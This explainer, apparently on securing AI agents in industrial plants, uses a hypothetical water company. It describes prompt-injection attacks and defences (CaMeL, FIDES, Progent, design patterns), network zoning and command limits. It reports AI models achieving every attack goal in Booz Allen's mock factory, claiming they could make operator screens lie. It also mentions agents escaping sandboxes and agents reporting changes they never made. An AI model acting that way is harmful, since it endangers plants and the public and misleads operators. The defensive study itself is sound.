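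Willison proposed the split between the two models in 2023. The split protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. If the plan is to find Bob's address in a chat channel and write to him, an attacker in the channel can supply a different address. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function written by the developer checks these records and allows or denies the call.

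*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this kind of agent mathematically and finds that an injection cannot add a call to a fixed plan. It can only cause the plan to use a wrong answer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a formal model of such agents, a change to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system labels as trusted. Both results depend on correct labels.

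Origin records can also miss a leak. Suppose the plan takes one branch if a private note says "yes" and another if it says "no". The records track the note's text, but an observer who sees which branch ran can tell what the note said.

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so a bad plan may run for a long time before it fails. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan first. It converts the plan's code into a diagram of possible steps, and a tool called a model checker searches every path through the diagram for violations. The water company could require the agent to read the current pressure before requesting a new one. If a plan skips the reading, the checker returns the offending path, and the privileged model can repair the plan before any tool runs. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

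*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to systems with several agents. Each agent treats what it receives through tools as untrusted data, so an injection that reaches one agent cannot steer the next agent's plan.

### FIDES: labels that spread

Microsoft's FIDES lets an agent plan as it goes and labels everything the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its two kinds of label, one for trust and one for secrecy. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

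Two basic rules let the agent take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it, and send data only to people allowed to read it. These rules soon block a plain agent from acting, because one outside email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model a question about it. The main model can also open the variable, but then its context becomes untrusted and the code blocks most consequential actions from then on.

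The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Unprotected agent | Plain agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 real attack successes against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its rules. AgentDojo's automatic scoring differed from their count in a few cases. Some of the events they discounted were actions that FIDES's rules permitted, such as Slack messages without links, so the zero means that no attack broke the rules.

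The team also chose the labels with hindsight, marking a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. It would have to label more of its data as untrusted, and its agent would then complete fewer tasks, or risk missing a source.

The drop in completed tasks depends partly on the model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with variables. Querying the quarantined model adds delay and computation, which Costa and colleagues did not try to minimise.

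### What the rules cost compared with asking a person

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping Microsoft team, argues that such comparisons are unfair to the guarded agents. Systems like FIDES and CaMeL complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent, but few companies would let an unprotected agent take every action without approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools by itself and asks the user to approve other calls.

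They therefore counted how many tasks an agent completes without any human approval. Their own agent, Prudentia, adds to FIDES by telling the model which rules apply, so that it can plan around them. These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Plain agent, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Plain agent with labels and rules | 35.5% |
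| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

By this measure, the rules save work. The comparison assumes that the person approving the plain agent's calls would catch every attack, which, if anything, overstates that agent's security.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, attacks diverted the plain agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent. But WASP has only two ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

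With newer models, the rules prevent fewer attacks because fewer injections succeed in the first place. The rules also cause fewer tasks to fail, because newer models handle variables better. The guarantee does not depend on the model. When Shi and colleagues ran Progent with Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks unaided, Progent still cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

There is much less evidence from real deployments. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to widely used agent software, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the attack success rate stayed around 1%. But they tested it on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The 2026 results for FIDES come from its own developers. A company that adopts one of these systems now would be relying on benchmark results and on proofs about simplified agents.

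### The thief's account number

Suppose the thief emails the water company again, as supplier 118, with new bank details. If the agent is processing routine mail, its plan contains no call that edits bank details, and the email cannot add one. The harder case is the one that defeated the identity checks. The finance manager believes the email and asks the agent to update supplier 118's bank details from it. A CaMeL-style planner, which sees only the manager's request, writes three lines:

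```
message = find_email(supplier=118, topic="bank details")
account = extract_account_number(message)
update_supplier(supplier=118, bank_account=account)
```

When the plan reaches the third line, the gateway has these records:

| Part of the call | Origin | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to edit the supplier | Finance manager's request | Yes |
| Supplier 118 | Finance manager's request | Yes |
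| New account number | Email from outside, read by the quarantined model | No |

The company requires new account numbers to come from finance's own verification form. The log therefore reads: "Refused: update_supplier, supplier 118, bank_account. Value came from an external email. Required origin: finance verification form." The thief's wording has no effect because the code never reads it. Nikolaou and colleagues use a similar rule for payments, blocking any transfer if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount.

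Each system would need the right configuration to refuse this call. CaMeL needs a function that checks where `bank_account` came from. FIDES can also require individual arguments to be trusted, but the rules in its AgentDojo tests did not check arguments. Under those rules, the forged number would probably go through, because the decision to make the call came from the manager.

Progent's rules check an argument's value but not its origin. Given the manager's request, its model might write a rule that allows any new account number for supplier 118. After reading the email, the model might narrow the rule to allow only the thief's number. The solver would classify that change as a narrowing and apply it automatically. A fixed rule against changing bank details would stop the thief but also block every genuine change.

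A genuine change goes through when the finance manager calls the supplier on the phone number in the original contract and types the account number into the form. The code can verify that the account number came from the form, but not that anyone made the call. If a busy employee copies the thief's account number from the email into the form instead, the code will treat it as trusted.

### Simpler designs

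Some agents do not need origin records because their structure already keeps outside text from triggering harmful actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with the current kind of language model, so they ask which narrower agents would be. The six patterns they describe share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

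| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Affect the choice if it is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
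| Dual LLM | The planner refers to untrusted text only by a variable's name | Falsify the value in the variable |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database search |

The water company's separate reading agents, whose forms allow no free text, are close to map-reduce. For field crews, the company could use an action selector. A crew member might text "pump 4 is making that noise again", and the model would pick "show the work order", "report a fault" or "call the control room".

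The second pattern still leaves room for an attacker. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager, an injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the message, though it cannot change the recipient. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends using the pattern with other controls.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ten applications and found that five could use more than one pattern. They found only the dual LLM pattern suitable for a software engineering agent, which has to read unfamiliar code and documentation and act on what it learns.

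### Who writes the rules

A gateway enforces whatever rules it has, including wrong ones. Suppose each of the water company's six write tools takes four arguments, and each argument could come from any of the four outside sources or an employee. Somebody then has to make 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 yes-or-no decisions about which origins to accept. A careful person can do that in a few days. A large company with 200 write tools would face 4,000 such decisions, and its tools change every month.

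Language models can help draft the rules. Progent's model writes rules for each task, and CaMeLoT can turn a requirement in plain English into a formal one. For actions with serious consequences, a person who knows the work should read the draft, since a model can leave out a condition that the planner or finance manager considers obvious. The agent must not be able to edit the rules. If it can write to the folder that holds them, the gateway no longer meets the second condition of a reference monitor.

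Refusing actions by default makes mistakes easier to find. If someone forgets an "allow" rule, an employee complains the same day that the agent cannot reschedule an inspection. Nobody complains about an "allow" rule that is too broad, so the company may not learn of it until somebody misuses it.

### Harm that satisfies every rule

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the rights a task needs. In two AgentDojo travel tasks, for instance, false information about hotels leads the agent to recommend the wrong one. They left these tasks out of their tests because, they argued, even a person could not tell the difference. At the water company, a supplier could exaggerate its bearings' lifespan, and the agent would order them without exceeding any limit.

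Small permitted actions can also add up. With a limit of $2,000 per order and no daily total, a deceived agent could place twenty orders of $1,900 and spend $38,000. Rules that check each call separately cannot catch this, so the gateway has to keep running totals, as the safety layer in the Korean drying plant did.

The model's own mistakes can also pass the checks. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a new password if any bank transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions in variables. The model treated one large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted this as a success. No rule blocked the change because the model had used only trusted data, and a wrong guess would have passed the same checks.

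### A trusted source can be wrong

A trust label records who could have written a value, not whether the value is true. Mail servers can confirm that an email came from the supplier's domain. This check would stop many forgeries, but not emails sent by a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

Data from inside the plant can also be wrong. If a pressure sensor reads too low, the agent may request more pressure based on data correctly labeled as internal. The request would pass a check on the data's origin, and only a limit on the pressure the pipes can take would stop it. For some values, the gateway can also compare two independent sources, such as a second sensor on the same main, and refuse to act when they disagree.

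Companies will be tempted to relabel outside data as trusted because this makes the agent more useful. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might do this after a filter finds no injection in a document, but warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantee. The gateway's decision would then depend on another model's judgement of the attacker's text.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

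A task such as "Go through today's contractor notes and do whatever they need" has no fixed plan, because the notes determine the actions. Such tasks, which Costa and colleagues call data-dependent, make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but 44% of its banking tasks, where a user may ask the agent to read a bill and pay it. FIDES blocks many of these tasks by design, because reading the bill makes the context untrusted.

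Ordinary code can allow some actions by restricting the quarantined model to a fixed set of answers, such as "schedule an inspection", "order a part" or "no action". The planner then continues from the answer. A hostile note can still influence which answer the model gives, so the company should list only actions whose misuse it can tolerate. The number of answers also matters, because a single yes or no carries very little of an attacker's message, but 27 yes-or-no answers can encode an eight-digit account number.

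For the remaining notes, the agent can work at the "recommend" level. It reads everything and drafts a list of jobs, which a planner then enters. The company saves less time than it hoped, but the contractors' text no longer leads directly to a change.

### Ways around the gateway

These guarantees cover only the calls that reach the gateway. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent's code, but a tool built into the agent, such as a command line, may bypass the proxy. An agent that can run its own programs can also contact a database directly if it finds a password, so only the gateway should hold working credentials.

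FIDES and CaMeL also assume that each tool does only what it is supposed to do. If the gateway approves a call to look up a price and the tool's code also deletes a file, the check has worked as designed without preventing the deletion. Each tool needs its own narrow credential, so that a malicious one can do little beyond its stated job.

The gateway's own code is another possible weakness. Progent's rule check is a short loop, but it relies on a general-purpose library to read the rules and a large solver to compare them. The water company can keep its gateway closer to the reference monitor's third condition by using fixed rules for pumps and bank details, and automatically written rules only for less harmful actions, such as changing inspection dates.

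Software alone cannot provide complete mediation at the pumps. Basic Modbus has no login, so an engineer's laptop on the same network can change the pressure without going through the gateway.

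## Where in a plant's network may an agent sit?

The agent, like the engineer's laptop, could bypass the gateway if the network let it reach the pump controllers directly. The water company therefore has to decide where in its network the agent runs and which machines it can reach.

### Zones and conduits

The main standards for this decision are IEC 62443, an international series on the security of industrial control systems. To follow them, the owner of a plant divides its network into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of devices that need the same protection. A conduit is a group of connections between zones, such as those that carry sensor readings from the control room to the office. The owner decides what each conduit may carry and blocks all other traffic.

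Zones differ from the levels of the Purdue model, which sort equipment by what it does. Two pumps may do the same job, but if one supplies a hospital, the company can put it in its own zone with tighter rules.

The owner also sets a target security level for each zone and conduit, based on the threat it should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental misuse. Level 2 covers a deliberate attacker with simple means and general computer skills. Level 3 covers an attacker with sophisticated means and specific knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers one who also has extensive resources.

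Suppose the water company has four zones: the office, a buffer network, the control room and the pumps. The agent's software could run in any of the first three. But the agent reads emails and notes from outsiders, so installing it in the control room would bring their text in there too. An agent therefore deserves no more trust than the least trusted text it reads, wherever it runs.

### The buffer network

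A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, sits between the office and plant networks. Office and plant computers connect to servers in the buffer, never directly to each other. The water company can keep a copy of its sensor history there, so the agent can look up the vibration at pump 4 without accessing the original.

The plant can fill that copy through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A typical diode is a fibre-optic link with only a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other, so neither a software fault nor a stolen password can make data flow back over it. The sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it usually sends extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

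If a data diode is the only link, the agent cannot request a setpoint change. A planner who wants to follow its advice has to phone the control room, where an operator types in the new pressure. This may be good enough for a company that makes a few such changes a month.

A company that wants something faster can use a brokered request. Software in the office leaves the request in a queue in the buffer, and a program in the plant collects it. The firewall can then refuse every connection that starts outside the plant. The queue protects the plant's computers from direct contact with the office, but it does not make the requests safer, so a request for a dangerous pressure setting would still reach the plant.

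### What the agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advised plants to push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems standing access to the OT network. They recommend that data that has to reach the business network travel one way, through staging areas that the company audits. Any new connection an AI system needs into the plant should go through the existing buffer network or a jump host, a locked-down computer that remote users have to enter through.

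The guidance also advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety and delay. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions. It does not ban agents from requesting a setpoint, but it describes brokered transfer mainly for data leaving the plant. A request queue applies the same idea to requests entering the plant, which is riskier.

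CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* in April 2026 with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access merely because of where it is in the network, and defenders assume an intruder is already inside. The guide covers operational technology in general, and the "agents" it mentions are monitoring programs, but much of its advice also fits AI agents.

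CISA calls segmentation, which divides a network into separate parts, one of the most effective controls in OT, but says it is not foolproof. People connect networks that were meant to be isolated (air-gapped), misconfigure virtual networks and write firewall rules that allow too much. CISA therefore wants owners to keep checking and enforcing the separation, and to avoid buying equipment that relies on isolation for its security.

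Some of its other advice affects the water company's design directly:

- Office and plant should have separate login systems, because an intruder can use shared credentials to cross from one to the other.
- Where the equipment allows it, the owner should set read and write permissions for individual values in a controller.
- Each zone should be able to keep running when the others are cut off. The pumps must hold their last pressure target if the agent, the queue and the whole office disappear.
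- Operators need emergency access that security controls cannot block.
- The owner should patch devices at the boundary more often than the controllers behind them.

The last point matters because a buffer network consists of services that both sides can reach. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through such a service, which was there to install software packages.

### Four placements compared

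Suppose each of the water company's six pump controllers has 40 values that a command can change, such as the pressure target, the motor's acceleration and the alarm limits. The table shows how many of these 240 values a fully compromised agent could change from each placement if the boundaries hold.

| Where the agent runs | What it can read | What it can change in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Office, with exported data | Copies of sensor readings | None of the 240 values |
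| Buffer network, with a request queue | The same copies, and the queue | 6 pressure targets, if the plant accepts the requests |
| Plant supervision, beside the SCADA software | Live readings | All 240 values, and what operators see on their screens |
| Engineer's laptop or remote session | Whatever the engineer can open | All 240 values and possibly the controllers' programs, while the session is open |

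**In the office**, a compromised agent can still do harm by giving bad advice or leaking what it reads. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting plant data in one place helps attackers plan a more precise attack, and that network diagrams and control logic stay valuable to attackers for years. A maintenance agent, for example, needs vibration readings but probably doesn't need the network diagram.

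**In the buffer**, the agent can request changes to the pressure targets and nothing else. But the buffer also holds the jump host and other shared servers, which a compromised agent could attack from inside the same network. An agent that reads email would also bring outside text into a network meant to keep outsiders away from the plant. The company can avoid both problems by leaving the agent in the office and putting only the queue in the buffer.

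An agent **beside the SCADA software** has fresher data and can keep working without the office network. The company could restrict the agent's SCADA account to six values, but if the agent's computer can also reach the controllers over basic Modbus, a compromised agent could bypass the SCADA software. If the agent relies on a cloud model, the plant also needs an internet connection, although the agencies suggest asking vendors whether their products can run without one. They note that some OT devices now have AI built in, and that some of these need the internet to work. A plant may end up with an agent in this position just by replacing a device.

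**On an engineer's laptop**, an agent can do whatever the engineer can. CISA recommends a jump host with multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), recorded sessions and time limits. These measures work better against a stolen password than against an agent on the laptop. Once the engineer enters the code, an agent that can control the screen can click in the same window. The recording shows this as the engineer's session, although CISA and ASD's ACSC want logs to distinguish an AI system's identity from those of users and machines. For jobs that need this much access, such as loading new code onto a PLC, the company can use a separate computer with no email or general-purpose agent.

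Time limits also help less than they seem to. If the engineer connects for two hours a week instead of leaving the session open, an attacker has about 99% less time to use it, but two hours may still be plenty for an automated attack.

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

On October 6, 2026, the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published tests that give some idea of that speed. In an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, it built a mock factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the AI models received the network boundaries but no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. They achieved all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model took its first action in the control zone little more than 16 minutes after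 breaching the perimeter.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the test plant had separate office, intermediate and production zones. The models therefore faced the kind of boundary that the water company would rely on. People had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. Neither report says whether the 16 minutes include waiting for approval, so an unsupervised attack might be faster. It might also fail more often, if the approvers in the test caught the models' mistakes.

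Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models, blocked some actions and flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a local control setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. Such a setting normally reserves control for someone standing at the machine, so it can work even after an intruder has crossed every network boundary. The models often found another method or route when they met a barrier, but the delay is useful if somebody is watching and can act in time.

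In the finding most relevant to placement, a model discovered that a single SCADA gateway held live, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to all of them over the plant's own connections. A firewall that allowed the gateway's normal traffic would probably have let those commands through. The model also wrote that it could make the operators' screens "lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this capability, and that no real operator was deceived by false measurements.

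The results also matter for choosing an IEC 62443 security level. Levels 2 and 3 differ partly in how much the attacker is assumed to know about industrial systems, and these models supplied that knowledge themselves. If the results hold in other settings, an owner who chose level 2 because few attackers understood its equipment may need to reconsider that choice.

Booz Allen's results warrant caution. The company calls them preliminary, has not named the two models, and chose both the objectives and the environment. It also sells protection against such attacks, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 OT security assessments. Nobody seems to have replicated the tests independently.

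These models were also told to attack, whereas the water company's agent has a maintenance job and an approved route to the pumps. The tests therefore cannot show how often the agent would misuse that route. They are better evidence of what could happen if an attacker took over the agent, or gained access to the computer it runs on, and tried to get further into the network.

Attackers do not need AI to disrupt utilities. Help Net Security reports that attacks over six months disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding. It says nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. In a separate case from May, the security company Dragos found that an intruder in Mexican government networks had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to identify a water-sector management interface as a route towards OT. Dragos found no evidence that the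 intruder reached the control systems.

### The water company's request path

The water company leaves its agent in the office and puts a queue in the buffer. The gateway that writes to the pump controllers sits in the control room's zone. Suppose a planner wants to lower the pressure at pump 4 from 5.0 to 4.6 bar:

```
OFFICE         planner --> writing agent --> policy gateway

|

| 1. leaves request

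v
BUFFER         copy of sensor history       request queue
                        ^                         |
                        | readings                | 2. plant collects
                        | pushed out              v    request
CONTROL ROOM   sensor history               pump gateway <-- 3. operator

|             confirms

| 4. writes one value

v
PUMPS                                       controller, pump 4
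```

1. The agent proposes the change, and the policy gateway in the office checks it and sends it to the queue. The queue accepts only a form with a pump number, a pressure and the planner's token. Its software checks that the token is valid and that the planner still has the right to make the request. It then replaces the token with its own signature.
2. Every 30 seconds, the pump gateway opens a connection to the queue and collects any waiting requests. The firewall refuses connections in the other direction.
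3. The pump gateway verifies the signature with a key stored in the plant and looks up in its own table which pumps the planner and the agent may adjust. It then shows the request to an operator.
4. If the operator confirms, the gateway writes the new pressure to the controller. The measured pressure travels outwards with the other readings, so the agent can see whether the change took effect.

The token is checked in the buffer because CISA advises against linking the office's and the plant's login systems. Checking it there also prevents a five-minute token from expiring while the request waits for an operator. However, an attacker who takes over the queue can forge a planner's request. The forged request can change only the six pressure targets, and the operator sees it before it takes effect.

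The agent's work needs only five kinds of connection across or into these zones: from the office to the queue and to the copied history, from the original history to the copy, and from the pump gateway to the queue and to the controllers. The company can block any other connection the agent's computer tries to make.

The short list also makes intruders easier to notice. According to InfoCom, the attacking models became less visible when they used the plant's own protocols and trusted connections. CISA says that OT networks change little, which makes it practical to define valid behaviour in advance. If only the SCADA server and the pump gateway ever write to a controller, a write from any other machine should raise an alarm, even if the command looks ordinary.

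### Is existing zoning enough?

A plant manager might argue that the company divided its network into zones years ago and the agent is just one more office program, and there is some support for this view. CISA and ASD's ACSC want new AI connections to use the boundaries a plant already has. According to *Zero Trust in OT*, a post by the OT security vendor Nozomi Networks, the International Society of Automation, which develops the IEC 62443 standards, published a paper in August 2024 on how those standards can achieve the aims of zero trust.

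For an agent that only reads exported data, the manager is largely right if the existing boundaries work as designed. The company should test those boundaries, because a forgotten firewall rule from an old maintenance contract could give the agent's computer a direct route to a controller.

An agent that requests changes needs a new conduit, which the company did not assess when it first divided the network into zones. The company has to decide again what may cross and who may send it, and assess how much damage the worst permitted message could do. IEC 62443 makes that assessment part of zoning, so the standards do not support relying on a division made years ago.

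Even a well-designed conduit will carry a bad command. Suppose the planner asks to lower a pressure of 5 bar by 0.4 bar and the agent leaves out the minus sign, as models did in Hofmann and colleagues' motor test. The request is now for 5.4 bar. It comes from a real planner through the approved agent, names the right pump and carries a valid signature. If the operator does not notice the mistake, the gateway raises the pressure in a main that the planner wanted to protect. A firewall cannot detect this error, and the gateway can catch a dangerous value only if somebody has configured it with the main's pressure limit.

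## How is a command kept within what the process can bear?

A limit in the pump gateway keeps the process inside its safe operating envelope, the range of states and commands that endanger neither equipment nor people. If the main can take only 5.2 bar, the limit stops a request for 5.4 bar. If the main can take 6 bar, the request goes through, because the limit can't detect that the agent dropped a minus sign. The planner then gets the wrong pressure, but nothing breaks.

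Engineers usually protect that envelope with several layers, because any one of them can fail.

### Layers from the equipment outward

Suppose pumps 1 and 2 fill a storage tank that should never hold more than 4.0 m of water. From the tank outward, the layers could look like this:

1. Mechanical protection needs no computer. An overflow pipe at 4.3 m carries surplus water away, and on the mains a relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring. Both have a fixed capacity, so an overflow pipe sized for one pump may not keep up with two.
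2. A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. It has its own sensor, its own logic and its own way to act. Here, a float switch at 4.1 m cuts the power to both pumps.
3. PLC interlocks are conditions in the program that runs the pumps. One of them might keep a pump from starting against a closed valve. Anyone who can change the program can remove them.
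4. Limits on setpoints and their rate of change apply to requests. The target for a main might have to stay between 4.0 and 5.2 bar and move by no more than 0.1 bar a minute, because a sudden change can send a damaging surge through the pipes even when both values are safe.
5. A supervisor watches the process while an untrusted controller, such as an agent, is in charge, and takes over before it is too late.

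An agent's request meets these layers in reverse order. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) models this in a simulated chemical plant where 11 safety functions can override the agent. Even a safety function can fail at the last step. For example, it may order a gas vent to open fully when a fault has limited the vent to 20% of its range. The simulated reactor therefore benefits from a relief valve as well.

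Several published agent systems put the fourth layer in ordinary code close to the hardware. In the Korean drying plant, Joo and Kim's code checks the setpoint, the size of the change and whether a person has recently changed something. It then writes the value, reads it back and logs it. The read-back is useful because the agents sometimes reported changes they had never made.

*APEXA* (2026) describes agents at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Before any motor moves, the server that drives it checks the limit switches, the permitted positions, the speed and the length of a continuous movement. An extra guard applies to moves of more than half the range. The paper reports "0/200" for these checks, which apparently means that none of 200 unsafe commands got through.

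Limits that protect a machine don't necessarily protect what it is making. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) covers a coating machine whose own control software limits what the agent can do. That software has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can satisfy every limit and still produce a bad mirror. According to the paper, nobody has tested these limits against deliberate attempts to break them.

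### How fast may the tank fill?

A fixed limit on flow is crude, because the safe flow depends on how full the tank is. Suppose the tank has an area A of 50 m², a level h of 3.8 m and a level limit H of 4.0 m. The reaction time T is 300 seconds: up to 60 until the next level reading, up to 60 for the gateway to respond, and 180 for a large inlet valve to close slowly enough to avoid a surge.

If q is the net inflow, meaning water in minus water out, the level can rise by qT/A before anyone can stop it. The gateway should therefore permit q only if

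h + qT/A ≤ H, which is the same as q ≤ A(H − h)/T.

With these numbers, the bound is 50 × 0.2 / 300 ≈ 0.033 m³/s.

If the agent requested 0.05 m³/s, the level would rise 0.3 m in 300 seconds and reach 4.1 m, where the float switch trips. The gateway can refuse the request, which makes the mistake easier to notice, or reduce it to 0.033 m³/s. Reducing it keeps water flowing, but the gateway has to tell the agent the actual flow, or the agent will plan its next step using the wrong one.

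A command that is safe when it is sent may become unsafe later. When the tank is at 3.0 m, the bound is 0.167 m³/s, so the same request for 0.05 m³/s passes. If the agent then crashes and nobody sends another command, the tank reaches 4.0 m about 17 minutes later.

The net inflow can also change without a command. If the pumps deliver 0.08 m³/s and the town uses 0.05, the net inflow is 0.03, which the gateway permits at 3.8 m. If the town's use drops to 0.02 at night, the net inflow doubles to 0.06, enough to raise the level to 4.16 m in 300 seconds. To be safe, the gateway has to calculate the limit from the lowest plausible demand. At 3.8 m, this limits the pumps to 0.033 + 0.02 = 0.053 m³/s.

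### A supervisor that takes over

Conditions change after a command goes through, so the system has to keep applying the rule. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, does this by pairing a complex controller that performs well but isn't fully trusted with a simple one that does less but that engineers have verified. A switch leaves the complex controller in charge for as long as the simple one could still bring the process back to safety.

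The switch therefore has to act before the level reaches the limit. At the tank, the simple controller closes the inlet valve, and the whole reaction takes up to 300 seconds. If the pumps deliver 0.08 m³/s and demand falls to 0.02 m³/s, the level could rise by another 0.36 m during that time. The switch should therefore act at 4.0 − 0.36 = 3.64 m, even if the town is still using plenty of water. If it waited for demand to fall, the valve might close too late.

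The simple controller also needs a safe action, which isn't always to switch equipment off. A tank that nobody refills eventually leaves the town without water, so the controller needs a lower limit too. In *OperAItor*, the first response to high reactor pressure is to stop the heating and open the vents while fresh feed keeps flowing, because the feed helps absorb heat. The safety functions restrict the feed only if the pressure keeps rising.

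In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to slow decisions. Their agents plan a recovery after a fault, and if they find no acceptable plan within a fixed time, a separate safety system takes over.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch makes one abrupt handover. A control barrier function can tighten the limit gradually as the process approaches the edge of its envelope. It is a function b of the process state that is positive inside the envelope, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller may use any command that satisfies

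db/dt ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the envelope, b is large and may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it has to fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A process that starts inside and always satisfies this condition stays inside.

For the tank, b = H − h is the remaining height. It changes at the rate −q/A, so the condition becomes q ≤ αA(H − h), which is the earlier tank rule when α = 1/T. If the inflow always equals the bound, the remaining 0.2 m shrinks to about 0.07 m after 300 seconds and never reaches zero.

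In a larger plant, software searches for the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested. Here it just picks the smaller of 0.05 and 0.033.

The guarantee requires a correct model, an accurate measurement, frequent checks and at least one permitted command at every moment. The last condition is easy to establish with one tank, but the *OperAItor* plant has 113 variables. In four scenarios where its condenser lost cooling, no single action the researchers evaluated kept the simulated plant inside its envelope. A command filter can't help in such a case, and the remaining options are to shut down the plant or find a combination of actions that works.

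### Language models above the limits

Designs from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in what their checks know about the plant.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* uses a finite-state machine, a list of a plant's modes and the permitted moves between them. After a fault, the model proposes a route back to normal operation, and a simulator rejects any move that isn't on the list. The model can then correct its plan up to five times. Vyas, Gill and colleagues extend this approach with checks against interlocks, operating limits and a simulation of the process.

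In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) give each control loop its own agent and settle conflicts with fixed rules. In a barn, for example, one agent might call for more ventilation to remove moisture while another calls for less to keep the animals warm. A selector then takes the higher or lower value according to a priority that engineers set in advance. A second version uses a Claude model as the coordinator, which would make the outcome of a conflict less predictable unless the fixed rules stayed in place beneath it.

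In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026), the model can only observe and propose. Ordinary code checks its proposals against the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how a plant's pipes, valves and sensors connect. The code checks whether a valve exists, whether anything can move it, how it behaves when it fails and what lies downstream.

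The remaining designs predict what a command will do. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecasting model to predict the level of a water tank. When the forecast exceeds a limit, a language model suggests three ways to drain the tank. A formula lowers the forecast by the amount of water each option would remove, and the code picks the option with the lowest predicted peak.

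*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), an independent preprint, uses a full simulation of a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. A DeepSeek model proposes purity targets every five minutes. The code then copies the column's state, simulates the next 30 minutes and blocks the targets if the column would cross any of nine limits.

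The baselines in the table are two standard controllers. A PID controller uses a fixed formula to correct the gap between the target and the measurement, while model-predictive control (MPC) calculates its commands from a mathematical model of the process.

| Design | Plant or simulator | Baseline | Result | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
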